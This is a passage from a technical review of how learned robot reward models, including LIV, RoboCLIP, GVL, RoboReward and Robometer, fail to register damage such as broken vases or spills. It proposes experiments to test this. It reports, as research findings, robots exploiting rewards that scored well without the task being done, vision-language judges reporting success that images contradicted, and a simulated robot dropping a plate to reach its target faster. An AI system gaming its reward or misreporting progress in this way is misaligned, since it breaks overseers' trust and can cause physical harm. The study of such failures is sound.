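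The researchers sorted the videos into successes and failures using the simulator's measure of whether the task was done. An attempt that closed the drawer but knocked over the cup would have counted as a success, so training would have pulled it towards the instruction "closing drawer" instead of teaching the model to avoid the accident. Larger collections have followed, such as the one described in RoboPapers' *Robometer*, which contains more than a million robot attempts, including many failures. Their usefulness for teaching care also depends on how researchers classify an attempt that finishes the task but breaks something.

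## Rewards specified in words or by one video: LIV and RoboCLIP

LIV and RoboCLIP, both from 2023, accept a typed sentence as the goal, such as "put the cup on the coaster", which is easier to provide than a photo of the finished scene or a video demonstration. LIV compares the sentence with single images, while RoboCLIP compares it with a video of the whole attempt and also accepts a demonstration video instead of a sentence. A user who wants care could add "gently" or "without spilling", though whether this works depends on how the two models respond to such words.

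### How LIV connects pictures to sentences

VIP learns how far each frame is from the last frame of its clip. LIV learns this and also learns to match the last frame with the clip's caption. If the frame and caption end up close together in the embedding, a robot whose camera image gets closer to the caption also gets closer to the finished scene.

Ma and colleagues started from CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Both produce embeddings of the same length, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. The comparison uses cosine similarity, written c(a, b) here, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a frame o and goal image g, VIP's distance becomes d(o) = −50 × c(o, g). The 50 is there because cosine similarity only runs from −1 to 1, while VIP's values go down to −50. LIV's training loss is

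L = (1 − γ) E[d(o₀)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o))] − E[log(exp c(g, l) / M)]

The first two terms are VIP's loss. In the third, l is a caption, g is the last frame of its own clip, and M is the average of exp c(g′, l) over the last frames g′ of all the clips in the training batch. Suppose a batch has three clips, and a caption has a similarity of 0.6 to its own last frame and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two. The third term is then about −0.28, whereas it would be 0 if all three similarities were equal. Minimizing this term raises each caption's similarity to its own last frame relative to the others.

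Ma and colleagues proved that the two parts are closely related. If the caption is the goal and each clip is its last frame repeated, VIP's loss reduces to the third term plus a constant. They therefore gave the two parts equal weight. In pretraining they also included VIP's loss with captions as goals, because this had worked better in early experiments.

The network learned from the 90,000 EPIC-Kitchens segments, about 20 million frames. The reward for each step is the increase in the image's similarity to the user's sentence. As with VIP, these rewards telescope, so without discounting, only the first and last images affect the total.

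### LIV's planning results

Ma and colleagues tested the reward in two simulators. In FrankaKitchen, a planner chose among 128 sequences of 50 movements for tasks such as opening a microwave, with the arm starting near the right object. In Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks, it chose among 200 sequences of 20 movements for tasks involving a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. They also repeated the kitchen test with random sentences to check whether the reward depended on the sentence's meaning.

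The table compares LIV with two earlier rewards. R3M's reward came from human video with written descriptions, and LOREL's came from robot recordings with instructions. "Fine-tuned" means LIV was trained further on recordings from the same simulator.

| Reward | Kitchen, correct sentence | Kitchen, random sentence | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIV, human video only | 1.3% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 20.0% | 0.0% | 55.2% |
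| R3M, human video only | 8.8% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| LOREL | 9.6% | 0.0% | 47.9% |

When goals were given as sentences, the version of LIV trained on human video beat unmodified CLIP, which scored 0% in the kitchen and 18.2% in Meta-World. But human video alone was not enough in the kitchen, where LIV was close to useless until Ma and colleagues fine-tuned it on 250 demonstrations.

R3M did slightly better with random sentences than with correct ones. Ma and colleagues explain that R3M had learned to give higher scores to frames further apart in time, which usually look more different, so its reward rose with almost any visible change. This bias is especially bad for care, because a vase toppling over is a large visible change and could raise the reward.

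The fine-tuning data for Meta-World may have had a more useful bias. It came from 50,000 episodes in which the arm moved randomly, and the simulator labeled each episode with every task the arm happened to complete, as in "close drawer turn faucet right push black mug right". The third term of LIV's loss treats the last frame of that episode as a wrong match for the plain caption "close drawer", so the fine-tuned reward for closing the drawer may be a little lower if the mug also moves. Nobody seems to have checked this, and the labels cover only a fixed set of tasks. The planning tests measured only whether the robot did what the sentence asked.

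One video offers slight evidence that LIV's score responds to how a robot moves. As a robot put a hat on a bottle, the similarity fell for a while when the robot lifted the hat higher than it needed to. Ma and colleagues took this as evidence that LIV can detect inefficient actions. But lifting a cup unusually high may be the careful way to get it past a vase, and the same reward would briefly fall then too.

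### A sentence leaves out the vase

A goal photograph can show the vase, but the sentence "put the cup on the coaster" doesn't mention it, so the robot's final image can match the sentence equally well whether the vase is upright or in pieces.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an image's embedding has one part for the cup and coaster, which makes up 90% of its squared length, and another for the vase, which makes up the other 10%. Breaking the vase rotates the vase part by 90 degrees and leaves the other part unchanged. The image's similarity to the goal photograph drops from 1 to 0.9, but its similarity to the sentence stays the same, because the sentence matched only the cup and coaster.

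Real embeddings don't divide so neatly. The shards might lower the sentence's score a little by making the picture look less like one of a cup, or they could raise it. The size of the change would depend on how the vase overlaps with the sentence in the embedding, not on how bad the accident was. LIV's training should make the network somewhat less sensitive to the surroundings, since many clips with the same caption, such as "open cabinet", come from different kitchens.

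Leaving the vase out of the sentence has two advantages over a goal photograph. The sentence doesn't reward the robot for pushing the vase out of view, as an outdated photograph might, and it doesn't penalize harmless differences, such as a newspaper left on the table after the photograph was taken. The user could write a longer sentence that mentions the vase, but would then have to think of everything that might break, which was the difficulty with hand-written rewards.

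LIV's language scores were also noisier than its image scores. Ma and colleagues plotted both for videos of robots that the network had never seen. The language curves were less smooth, and in some videos they did not follow the task at all. A small drop caused by a vase would be hard to distinguish from that noise.

### RoboCLIP: one score for a whole episode

RoboCLIP gives no reward until the episode ends. Sontakke and colleagues record 128 frames, keep 32 of them, and crop each to the central 250 by 250 pixels. S3D, a video network trained on HowTo100M, turns the 32 frames into one embedding z_v. The same model turns the user's sentence or demonstration video into another embedding, z_d. The reward for the episode is their dot product:

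R = z_d · z_v

The score is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The researchers then train the robot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The robot repeats the task many times, and PPO makes behavior that earned high scores more likely.

RoboCLIP tested sentences on three Meta-World tasks, which were closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The sentence for the drawer was "robot closing green drawer". Before any training on the simulator's own reward, robots trained with RoboCLIP earned more than twice as much task reward as robots trained with GAIL and AIRL, two older methods for learning from demonstrations. GAIL and AIRL had the advantage of receiving a demonstration as exact simulator data rather than images.

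In Franka Kitchen, one video from the same simulator was enough to teach the robot to move a kettle and open sliding and hinged cabinets. Sontakke and colleagues also used videos from quite different settings, including an animated hand pressing a button and a phone recording of a person opening a fridge. RoboCLIP performed two to three times better than the older methods in the matching Meta-World tasks.

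On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup, the robot sometimes reached the object but didn't finish. Further training on a single robot demonstration, this time with the recorded actions, improved performance by about 200%.

These are good results for a video model that had never seen a robot. But the researchers used the simulator's own reward to choose the best version of each trained robot. Without it, they acknowledge, a person would have to monitor the robot's progress. For the kitchen tasks, that reward measures how close the object is to its target position, so neither the training nor the selection took damage into account.

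### What RoboCLIP can see of an accident

Because RoboCLIP scores the whole video, an accident can affect the reward even if it leaves no trace at the end. If the vase rocks and settles, VIP's and LIV's undiscounted totals stay the same, but RoboCLIP's embedding could differ because some of its 32 frames may show the vase tilting. In a separate test, Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP and gave it only the last image of each episode. That reward provided no useful signal, which suggests that RoboCLIP relies on earlier frames.

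Keeping every fourth frame can still hide a brief event. If the camera records 10 frames per second, the kept frames are 0.4 seconds apart. A vase takes about 0.39 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimeters high, so the whole fall could happen between two kept frames. The network would then receive one picture with the vase on the table and another without it. A light knock that lasts for one recorded frame has a one-in-four chance of being kept. Cropping may also remove a vase near the edge of the picture.

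Even a clearly visible accident doesn't necessarily lower the score. When the goal is a sentence, the score depends on whether the accident moves the video's embedding away from the sentence's. The dot product also increases with the length of an embedding, and Sontakke and colleagues don't adjust for length. In principle, a dramatic video could score higher than a calm one only because its embedding is longer.

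A demonstration video is a better standard of comparison. If the person in the video carries the cup steadily past an upright vase, a rollout in which the vase falls should usually look less similar to the demonstration. But the comparison covers everything in the two videos, including the room and the arm, so the vase may have little effect on the result.

### The swipe and the twirl

RoboCLIP provides the best evidence that any of the five rewards can pass on a person's or robot's manner of moving. In the Franka Kitchen demonstration for the sliding cabinet, the arm swung in a wide, quick arc. The trained robot copied this swipe, missed the cabinet on the first pass, and had to adjust before it touched the handle. For the hinged cabinet, the demonstrator twirled the arm's wrist, and the robot learned to do the same. It missed the handle but opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

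The tasks didn't require a swipe or a twirl, so both must have come from the reward. TCN also encourages a robot to copy its demonstrator, by comparing frames at matching times. RoboCLIP gives only a single score for the whole video, but that score still captured the style of the movement.

Neither movement was careful. A fast swing that misses its target could break something nearby, such as a vase. Pushing a door near its hinge takes more force, ten times as much at a tenth of the handle's distance from the hinge, and on a real cabinet that could damage the door or the robot. The robot copied the look of the movement more faithfully than the point of contact, though the point of contact matters more for safety.

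The same mechanism could presumably teach a robot to carry things slowly and steadily, but Sontakke and colleagues didn't try a careful demonstration. Absolute speed may also get lost, because S3D uses 32 frames regardless of the video's length. If a person takes 4 seconds to carry a cup and the robot takes 12, the motion in the two clips may appear equally fast. A user also couldn't convey care more strongly by filming several careful examples. RoboCLIP did worse with several demonstrations than with one, possibly because the average of several embeddings needn't correspond to any successful attempt.

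### Asking for gentleness

When the goal is a sentence, there is no movement to copy, so any care has to come from the words. Adding "gently" can do very little to make LIV reward gentle movement, because a single image of the finished scene seldom shows how the robot moved.

RoboCLIP's input at least includes the movement. *Learning Action Changes by Measuring Verb-Adverb Textual Relationships* (Moltisanti, Keller and colleagues, 2023) tested an S3D model trained on HowTo100M, the same kind of model that RoboCLIP uses. The paper was partly motivated by robotics, and gives the example of telling a robot to grasp fragile objects *gently*. The model had to classify videos by adverb, for instance as showing something chopped finely or coarsely. It selected the phrase whose embedding had the larger dot product with the video's embedding. RoboCLIP also computes its reward as a dot product.

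S3D chose the right adverb 56% of the time on an older, noisy set of instructional videos and 73.5% of the time on a new set that people had checked. Guessing would be right half the time. Using a simple table to pick the adverb more common with each verb, without looking at the video, was right 78.6% and 85.4% of the time. S3D scored lower even though its training data included videos from both tests.

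S3D's video features contain more information about manner than comparing them with a sentence recovers. Moltisanti and colleagues trained a small network on adverb labels, using these features as input. On a stricter measure that covered all ten adverbs in the new set, the network scored 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the table and 0.39 for S3D alone. The experiment did not test "carefully", because the researchers had dropped that word from the new set as too rare or too generic.

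Other video models have the same weakness. *Beyond Coarse-Grained Matching in Video-Text Retrieval* (Chen, Doughty and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could pick out a correct caption from up to 20 wrong versions, each made by changing one word, such as "slow" to "fast". A model scored 1 if it ranked the correct caption first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Ranking 21 captions at random would score about 0.17 on average. X-CLIP, a video model built on CLIP, scored 0.44 when the changed word was an adjective but only 0.20 when it was an adverb. On detailed captions for the Oops! accident videos, its adverb score was 0.18, close to chance.

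Training on such altered captions raised the adverb score on the first set to 0.47 and the verb score to 0.97. One reason for the gap may be that people seldom describe how something happens. In MSR-VTT, a popular collection of captioned videos, 92% of captions contain a verb and 9% contain an adverb.

More recent work finds that models of this type have trouble recognizing even the action itself. *InstrAct* (2026) cites evidence that video-text models rely heavily on objects and backgrounds rather than how an action unfolds. In *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) tested models on pairs of opposite actions, such as opening and closing a door. CLIP and three similar models scored between 48% and 53%, where chance was 50%. Models that can't distinguish opening a door from closing it are unlikely to recognize when someone closes it gently.

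LIV may do better on opposite actions because it also learns from the order of frames. In example videos of a robot opening and then closing a fridge, its scores for the two actions moved in opposite directions. This helps a robot choose the right task but not do it gently.

RoboCLIP copied the swipe and twirl when it compared one video with another, while the adverb tests compare video with text, so these results need not conflict. A video embedding may contain plenty of information about motion that has no reliable counterpart in the text embedding. If so, a RoboCLIP user who wants gentle handling would do better to supply a video of it than to describe it in words.

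### Asking for no spills

"Without spilling" describes a result, so LIV could in principle check it in the final image, but CLIP-type models handle words like "without" poorly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested them with multiple-choice questions about what a picture does and doesn't show. Most scored at or just above the 25% expected from guessing, the best reached 39%, and newer models did no better. One likely cause is that negation is rare in the captions used for training, appearing in at most 0.7% of them according to figures cited in *Not Just What's There* (2026).

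A model that ignores "without" still reads "spilling", and this could make the reward worse than if the user had said nothing. Suppose the similarities for a clean rollout and one with a spill are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Sentence | Clean rollout | Rollout with a spill |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the cup on the coaster" | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| "Spilling coffee" | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two | 0.20 | 0.27 |

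If the model places "put the cup on the coaster without spilling coffee" halfway between the first two sentences, its scores for the rollouts are roughly proportional to the last row. The plain instruction gave the clean rollout a slightly higher score than the spill, but adding the warning would reverse that order, and the optimizer would then select the spill.

Nobody seems to have tested LIV or RoboCLIP as robot rewards with adverbs or negated instructions. The closest experiment used computer games. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rewarded game-playing programs for the similarity between their recent behavior and an instruction. When they changed instructions to "do not do" the action or to "avoid" it, the similarity stayed high for the prohibited behavior, even though they had included similar altered pairs in training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a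 game about exploring hazardous rooms, the program received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues found that the similarity also stayed high when the program had done only the first part of a two-part instruction. If the request were reworded to avoid negation, as in "put the cup on the coaster and keep the vase upright", a robot could therefore collect most of the reward for the cup and ignore the vase.

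To fix this, they gave a single fixed reward once the similarity passed a high threshold, and reduced it for instructions that the model seemed to recognize too often. This generally helped the programs learn. But it could make the reward worse at encoding care, because a clean rollout and a damaging one would earn the same reward if both passed the threshold, even if their scores differed slightly.

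Better text models might solve much of the problem. Bagad and Zisserman took a large language model that handles both text and video and fine-tuned it on 20,000 sets of three sentences chosen to teach it such distinctions. It then scored between 71% and 89% on the pairs of opposites. In another test, adding negation to the search queries lowered CLIP's rate of finding the right video among its top five results from 50.6% to 45.8%, while the fine-tuned model's rate barely changed, from 65.1% to 65.0%. The fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. The model could in principle replace S3D in RoboCLIP, though finding the right video in a collection is easier than ranking two nearly identical rollouts by how gently the robot moved.

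CLIP's own handling of negation may also be fixable. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found a direction in CLIP's embedding space that corresponds to negation. Adjusting embeddings along it made CLIP respond better to words like "no" without retraining.

RoboCLIP's own arithmetic suggests a simpler approach. In one experiment, Sontakke and colleagues took the embedding of a video of a robot pushing a button, subtracted the text embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". The result worked as a goal for closing the drawer. A user could similarly subtract "spilling coffee" from the goal, which would turn the reward into

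R = z_task · z_v − z_spill · z_v

The second term penalizes rollouts that look like a spill, so the reward does not depend on a model interpreting the word "without" correctly. With the invented similarities from the table, the clean rollout would score 0.20 and the spill 0.04. The penalty would only work if the model could distinguish a spill from an ordinary cup of coffee, and the reliance on objects that *InstrAct* describes makes that doubtful. The user would also have to name each kind of accident in advance.

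## Tests of whether progress rewards notice damage

Most of the predictions so far about how the five rewards treat damage are based on their design. The best evidence from real robots comes from Tian and colleagues, who tested three newer progress rewards rather than these five. Those rewards matched human judgments fairly well on tasks that involved picking up and placing objects, but only slightly better than chance on tasks with tools. In two recorded accidents, the predicted reward kept rising while a robot hit a bowl or spilled nuts.

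### Newer rewards against human ratings

The rollouts came from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot control programs on real arms. An evaluator writes an instruction, several programs attempt it from similar starting positions, and the evaluator rates the attempts without knowing which program made each one. Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each. Of these tasks, 427 involved picking up and placing objects, while only 47 involved a tool, such as a whiteboard eraser, and only 30 involved pouring.

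The three rewards compute progress scores differently. ReWiND is a network trained on successful robot demonstrations. Its target for frame t of a demonstration with T frames is t/T, so it should output 0.5 halfway through. It also learns to output 0 for altered copies of demonstrations, such as those with shuffled frames.

GVL involves no reward training. A vision-language model, which is a large model trained on images and text, receives the frames of a rollout in random order and scores each one from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 as the model. The last reward, Dopamine, is a vision-language model further trained to estimate progress, and it uses three camera views and a goal image.

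The researchers ranked pairs of rollouts by adding up each reward's scores over all frames and comparing the totals. The three rewards put 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as the human ratings on picking and placing. Agreement fell to the low-to-mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to 52% to 62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%.

These figures measure judgment of overall quality. An evaluator might mark a rollout down because the robot knocked something over, put the cup in an awkward spot or never grasped it, and the percentages don't separate these reasons.

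Adding up the scores could also cause some of the disagreement. Suppose two videos are 20 frames long. A hasty robot's score climbs steadily to 100 by frame 8 and stays there, for a total of 1,650. A careful robot's score reaches 100 only in the last frame, for a total of 1,050. If the hasty robot breaks a vase as it finishes and the model takes 20 points off every later frame, the hasty total is still 1,410. The model would have responded to the broken vase and still ranked the rollouts wrongly. (The numbers are invented.)

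### The lid and the nuts

The two accident videos are more direct evidence. Tian and colleagues filmed one of them on their own robot. The instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it carefully on the table "without colliding with the bowl". The lid knocked into the bowl, yet all three rewards stayed high. In the other video, a robot poured nuts from a cup towards a plate. Some landed beside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

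The lid video is especially informative because the instruction asked for care. GVL's prompt also told GPT-5 that it was a safety-aware evaluator and that a clear safety violation could score 0. GPT-5 still seems to have responded mainly to the lid getting closer to the table.

This may be partly because GVL asks the model to rate each frame independently. If the bowl stays upright, only the frames that show the contact contain evidence of the collision. But that can't explain the result with the nuts, which stay on the table in every later frame. The lack of touch or force readings can't explain it either because, as Tian and colleagues point out, people can judge such behavior accurately without them.

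Two videos can't show how often this happens, and the researchers presumably chose them because they illustrate the problem well. More broadly, the researchers argue that the models learned signs of progress that usually accompany success, and had too few examples of robots making progress while doing something people would reject.

### Why frame order hides the fault

Value-order correlation is the usual frame-order check on expert videos. A value of 1 means that the scores rise in step with time, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The measure is useful because a robot needs a reward that rises as the task advances. But expert videos contain few accidents, so a high value is almost no evidence of how the reward scores them.

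Using videos with accidents would make the test worse, because rank correlation with frame order would penalize a reward for dropping when damage occurs. Suppose a robot carries a cup to a coaster in 10 frames and topples a vase in frame 6. One reward is unaffected by the vase and rises by 10 each frame, from 10 to 100. Another rises in the same steps from 10 to 50, drops to 5 when the vase falls, and then rises by 10 each frame to 45. The first reward has a rank correlation of 1, while the second has only 0.33.

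The experiments in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) show that frame order reveals little about failure. The researchers trained versions of the same reward model on different data and tested them on robots and rooms outside the training set. Each version ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. The ranking score in the table is the share of pairs it put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order.

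| Training | Agreement with frame order | Ranking score | Average gap in final reward between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons between videos | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Agreement with frame order hardly changed, while the ranking score doubled. The first measure alone would have made the three versions look about equally good.

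*TOPReward* (2026) reports a similar gap on 279 robot attempts, of which 129 failed. When attempts were scored by GVL's agreement with frame order, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 73% of the time. This rose to about 94% when the score was based on the same vision-language model's answers about whether the robot had finished the task. Agreement with frame order does reflect some failures, because GVL's scores stop rising when a robot stalls, but there is no such sign when a robot breaks a vase and then finishes smoothly.

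### Showing GVL what went wrong

If the models lack examples of bad behavior, supplying some should help. Tian and colleagues tested this with GVL, which can use examples in its prompt without retraining. They first used a language model to condense the RoboArena evaluators' comments on each task into a few typical mistakes, such as grasping the right object but failing to release it. Adding these text descriptions to the prompt made little or no difference.

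Next they paired the descriptions with images from videos of real failures. Accuracy rose by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, where many failures are obvious, such as grabbing the wrong object. The images didn't help enough with tool use, where a bad attempt can look much like a good one.

For those harder cases, the researchers also gave GVL an example of a bad attempt with a score for every frame. No such scores existed, so they had GVL score the same pair of rollouts 10 times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the evaluator had. They used the worse rollout and its scores as the example. This improved accuracy by about 10%, even on tool use and pouring. In one video, a robot dropped a wiper, and GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included a scored example.

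A few examples changed the reward without any new training, which is encouraging. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so a user would need footage of failures at their own task. The scored examples may also be wrong in their details, since scores can rank two rollouts correctly for the wrong reason.

The weak effect of text makes it less likely that describing accidents in words will produce careful behavior. However, GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may make better use of the same descriptions.

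### Reward models trained on failures

Two projects from 2026 included failures in the training data. One of them, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), created failures from a large collection of robot demonstrations, nearly all successful. It kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. It also cut videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway. The training data also included real successes and failures from RoboArena. The model scores each rollout as a whole, from 1 to 5.

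On 2,831 test rollouts, the larger of Lee and colleagues' two models was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. GPT-5 was off by 0.81. Lee and colleagues then used their model's score as the only reward for a real arm. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When a person gave the rewards, the success rates were 75% and 90%.

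The manufactured failures can't teach the model about damage, because changing the instruction or cutting the end off a successful video doesn't add any damage to the footage. The scoring guide for these examples also covers only the final state, and it gives the top score to any rollout that meets all the requirements of the instruction. A robot told to "put the cup on the coaster" would get the top score for doing so even if it also broke a vase.

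When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without the manufactured failures, its average error on the whole test rose from 0.85 to 1.45. On the RoboArena part, the error stayed at about 0.80, so the manufactured failures didn't improve the model's judgment of those rollouts. RoboArena's real failures may include damage that led evaluators to give lower scores.

Robometer learns from comparisons as well as progress. Given two videos with the same instruction, it learns to pick the more successful one, so nobody has to decide how much progress a failed attempt made. Its training data come from more than a million videos, about 13% of them from sources that include failed or mediocre attempts. Another 37,030 are clips of people from EPIC-Kitchens, the source of LIV's footage. Robometer's ranking score is 0.64, and the two RoboReward models score 0.50 and 0.47. If there were no ties,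 these scores would mean that Robometer put about 82% of pairs in the right order and the RoboReward models about 75% and 74%.

To test how well Robometer detects failures, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues collected 100 rollouts of seven tasks, 70 of which were failures. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills. In the other half, the robot stalled or stopped too early. The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only when a model catches most failures and raises few false alarms. Robometer scored 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the smaller RoboReward model. On pouring pebbles, the scores were 0.83 and 0.73.

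This is the best evidence that a model built around progress can respond to a spill. In another video, a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder, and Robometer's score fell sharply while RoboReward's stayed high. But both accidents undo progress, because the marker is no longer on its way to the holder and the spilled pebbles aren't in the container, so a reward for completion alone should respond to them. These results don't cover a case where a vase falls while the marker goes safely into the holder. The failures Yang and colleagues used for Adapt2Reward don't include such a case either.

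Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no access to contact forces and wasn't trained to predict safety-critical states. It also processes eight frames at a time. If those frames were spread evenly over a 12-second rollout, they would be about 1.7 seconds apart, so a vase could rock and settle between two of them.

It is also unclear how well the models generalize to new kinds of failure. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on simulated rollouts from 50 tasks. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 75% of the time, but the two RoboReward models did so only 54% and 52% of the time. The researchers' own model did so more than 99% of the time, though it had trained on other rollouts of the same tasks.

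### When the reward is the robot's only teacher

A robot that practices against a reward can discover mistakes that never appear in a fixed set of test videos. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SOLE-R1* with robots that started with random movements, had no demonstrations, and learned only from the reward. A vision-language model produced the reward by writing a short explanation of what had changed at each step and then estimating progress.

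With SOLE-R1, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5. Robots that learned from LIV, another reward in the comparison, almost never succeeded outside the Meta-World simulator. This suggests that LIV's score is a weak guide even to task completion when a robot has to learn from scratch.

Schroeder and colleagues compared the progress each model reported with the progress the robot had made. With GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models, robots often found behavior that scored well without doing the task. The researchers reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. For GPT-5, 42% of failures came from the model reporting success that the images contradicted, compared with 9% for SOLE-R1.

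SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief contact or change of state, such as a latch releasing. When a robot is learning to open a door, this error withholds reward the robot has earned. In a test of care, the same error would mean missing the moment an elbow touches a vase.

The training labels don't account for damage either. Schroeder and colleagues inserted random movements into simulated demonstrations, which gave the model realistic examples of things going wrong. But they calculated progress from the distance between the gripper and the object and the distance between the object and its goal. If a random movement knocked over something else, the label stayed the same. They list among the limitations that SOLE-R1 is not a substitute for robot safety mechanisms, and that physical robots still need external constraints, monitoring and validation.

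### A household score that ignores breakage

Like the rewards, the measures researchers use to judge finished robots can fail to register damage. BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities, and its standard measure, the Q-score, is the share of a task's goals met at the end. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can therefore drop an appliance, pick it up and still get full credit for putting it in the cabinet.

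A stricter version of the Q-score, called sQ, counts a goal only if the robot also handled the object safely and, for things like mugs and bottles, kept it within 30 degrees of its original angle. In one kitchen task, a robot put three appliances in a cabinet but left the door open, for a Q-score of 3/4. Its sQ was 2/4 because it had dropped the mixer on the way.

Another version, seQ, adds a goal for each supporting object, such as a table or chopping board. The robot fails that goal if it drops the object, creates another hazard with it or moves it more than 10 centimeters. Touching the object is allowed. Rasouli and colleagues applied these scores to RLC and Comet, the top two control programs from a 2025 competition, on 20 tasks.

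| Score | RLC | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Q, final state only | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| sQ, with penalties for mishandling | 0.239 | 0.173 |
| seQ if no supporting object had been disturbed | 0.395 | 0.338 |
| seQ as measured | 0.356 | 0.304 |

The last two rows are higher than the first two because a robot gets credit for every supporting object it leaves alone, even if it achieves nothing else. It is therefore more useful to compare the last two rows with each other. Each program lost about 10% of its score by disturbing supporting objects. RLC lost about 7% by mishandling the target objects, and Comet lost about 10%.

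These reductions probably understate the problem, because both programs met only about a quarter of the goals or fewer. A penalty can only remove credit that a robot has earned, so a more capable robot that was just as rough would lose more. When RLC tried to cook cabbage, for example, it averaged 1.5 violations involving supporting objects, but its Q-score was 0, so sQ had no credit to remove.

Rasouli and colleagues also note that violations are rare in the programs' training data but frequent when the programs control a robot. Training on careful examples was not enough to make these robots careful. Even seQ covers only objects within the scope of the task, so a vase that the task description doesn't mention could break without affecting any of the four scores.

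### How far the findings carry over

None of these studies tested whether TCN, VIP, DVD, LIV or RoboCLIP notices damage. These five older rewards learned mostly from videos of people, while the newer models rely mainly on robot data or large vision-language models. But the newer models also learn from progress, and how far their faults apply to each older reward depends on how closely its training resembles theirs.

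VIP and LIV most closely resemble ReWiND and Dopamine. ReWiND's target for a frame depends on how far through the video it comes, and VIP's distance depends on how many frames remain, so an accident in the training footage would still count as a step towards the goal. Dopamine, which scored the lid video highly, uses a goal image, as VIP does. The closest direct evidence on VIP comes from *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, in which a failed attempt still earned some reward. The robot's learned estimate of future reward didn't identify the point where that attempt went wrong either.

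That attempt failed to complete the task, and nothing was damaged. VIP's reward can register such failures in other cases. In the *VIP* (2022) experiments, when robots trained with it failed to put the toy watermelon on the plate, they had at least grasped the watermelon, while robots trained with other networks often only pushed it against the plate's edge.

The findings carry over less directly to TCN, and to RoboCLIP when its goal is a video. Both compare the robot with a demonstration, so a lid that hits a bowl at least differs from a demonstration in which it doesn't. The results for the three newer rewards don't show whether that difference is large enough to matter. When its goal is a sentence, RoboCLIP has no demonstration to compare the robot with. If GPT-5 gave a high score when the text included "without colliding with the bowl", there is little reason to expect an older and much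 smaller text model to do better.

DVD differs most from the rewards that Tian and colleagues tested, because it learns which task a video shows and does not estimate progress. It may well give the lid video a high score, but that would be because the same task label covers careful and careless attempts.

### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have tested any of the five rewards on pairs of rollouts in which both finish the task but only one does damage. The experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could have a robot arm repeat one recorded movement, carrying a cup to a coaster, and move a vase a few centimeters between runs so that the arm hits it in only one. The cup's path, speed and final position would be the same in both videos. A vase made of magnetic pieces could fall apart many times without harm, and beads could replace coffee.

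Each reward would get its usual kind of goal: a demonstration for TCN and DVD, a photograph for VIP, a sentence for LIV, and both a sentence and a video for RoboCLIP. The demonstrations and photographs should include the vase in some trials but not others, since several predictions about TCN and VIP depend on whether it appears. With 200 pairs, a reward unaffected by the vase would rank the clean rollout higher in about half of them, give or take 7 percentage points.

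The experiment also needs pairs in which the arm knocks over something harmless, such as an empty cardboard box the same size as the vase. If the score falls as much for the box as for the vase, the reward is responding to change in the picture rather than damage. Moving the vase also changes the picture slightly, so the researchers would have to measure that effect with runs in which the arm misses the vase in both positions. To test whether the reward responds to the manner in which the arm moves, they would pair a video of the arm passing the vase slowly at a distance with one of it passing quickly at close range, with the vase left standing in both.

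*WAtcher* (2026) offers a partial template for the test set. It pairs each of 300 candidate robot movements with the question of whether the movement would cause a hazard. Some movements drive a held object into the table or release it too early, and unaltered movements serve as controls. However, answering these questions requires predicting danger, whereas a reward has to rank two finished jobs.

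Ranking finished videos wouldn't show how a robot would act on the reward, so the last step would be to have a planner or training procedure maximize each reward and count the broken vases. This could reveal unexpected damage. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated robot trained on task reward alone learned to drop a plate because that got the plate to its target sooner. Researchers should repeat the count with wider searches, because a stronger planner may find damaging rollouts that a weaker one misses.

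## Ways to add care to a progress reward

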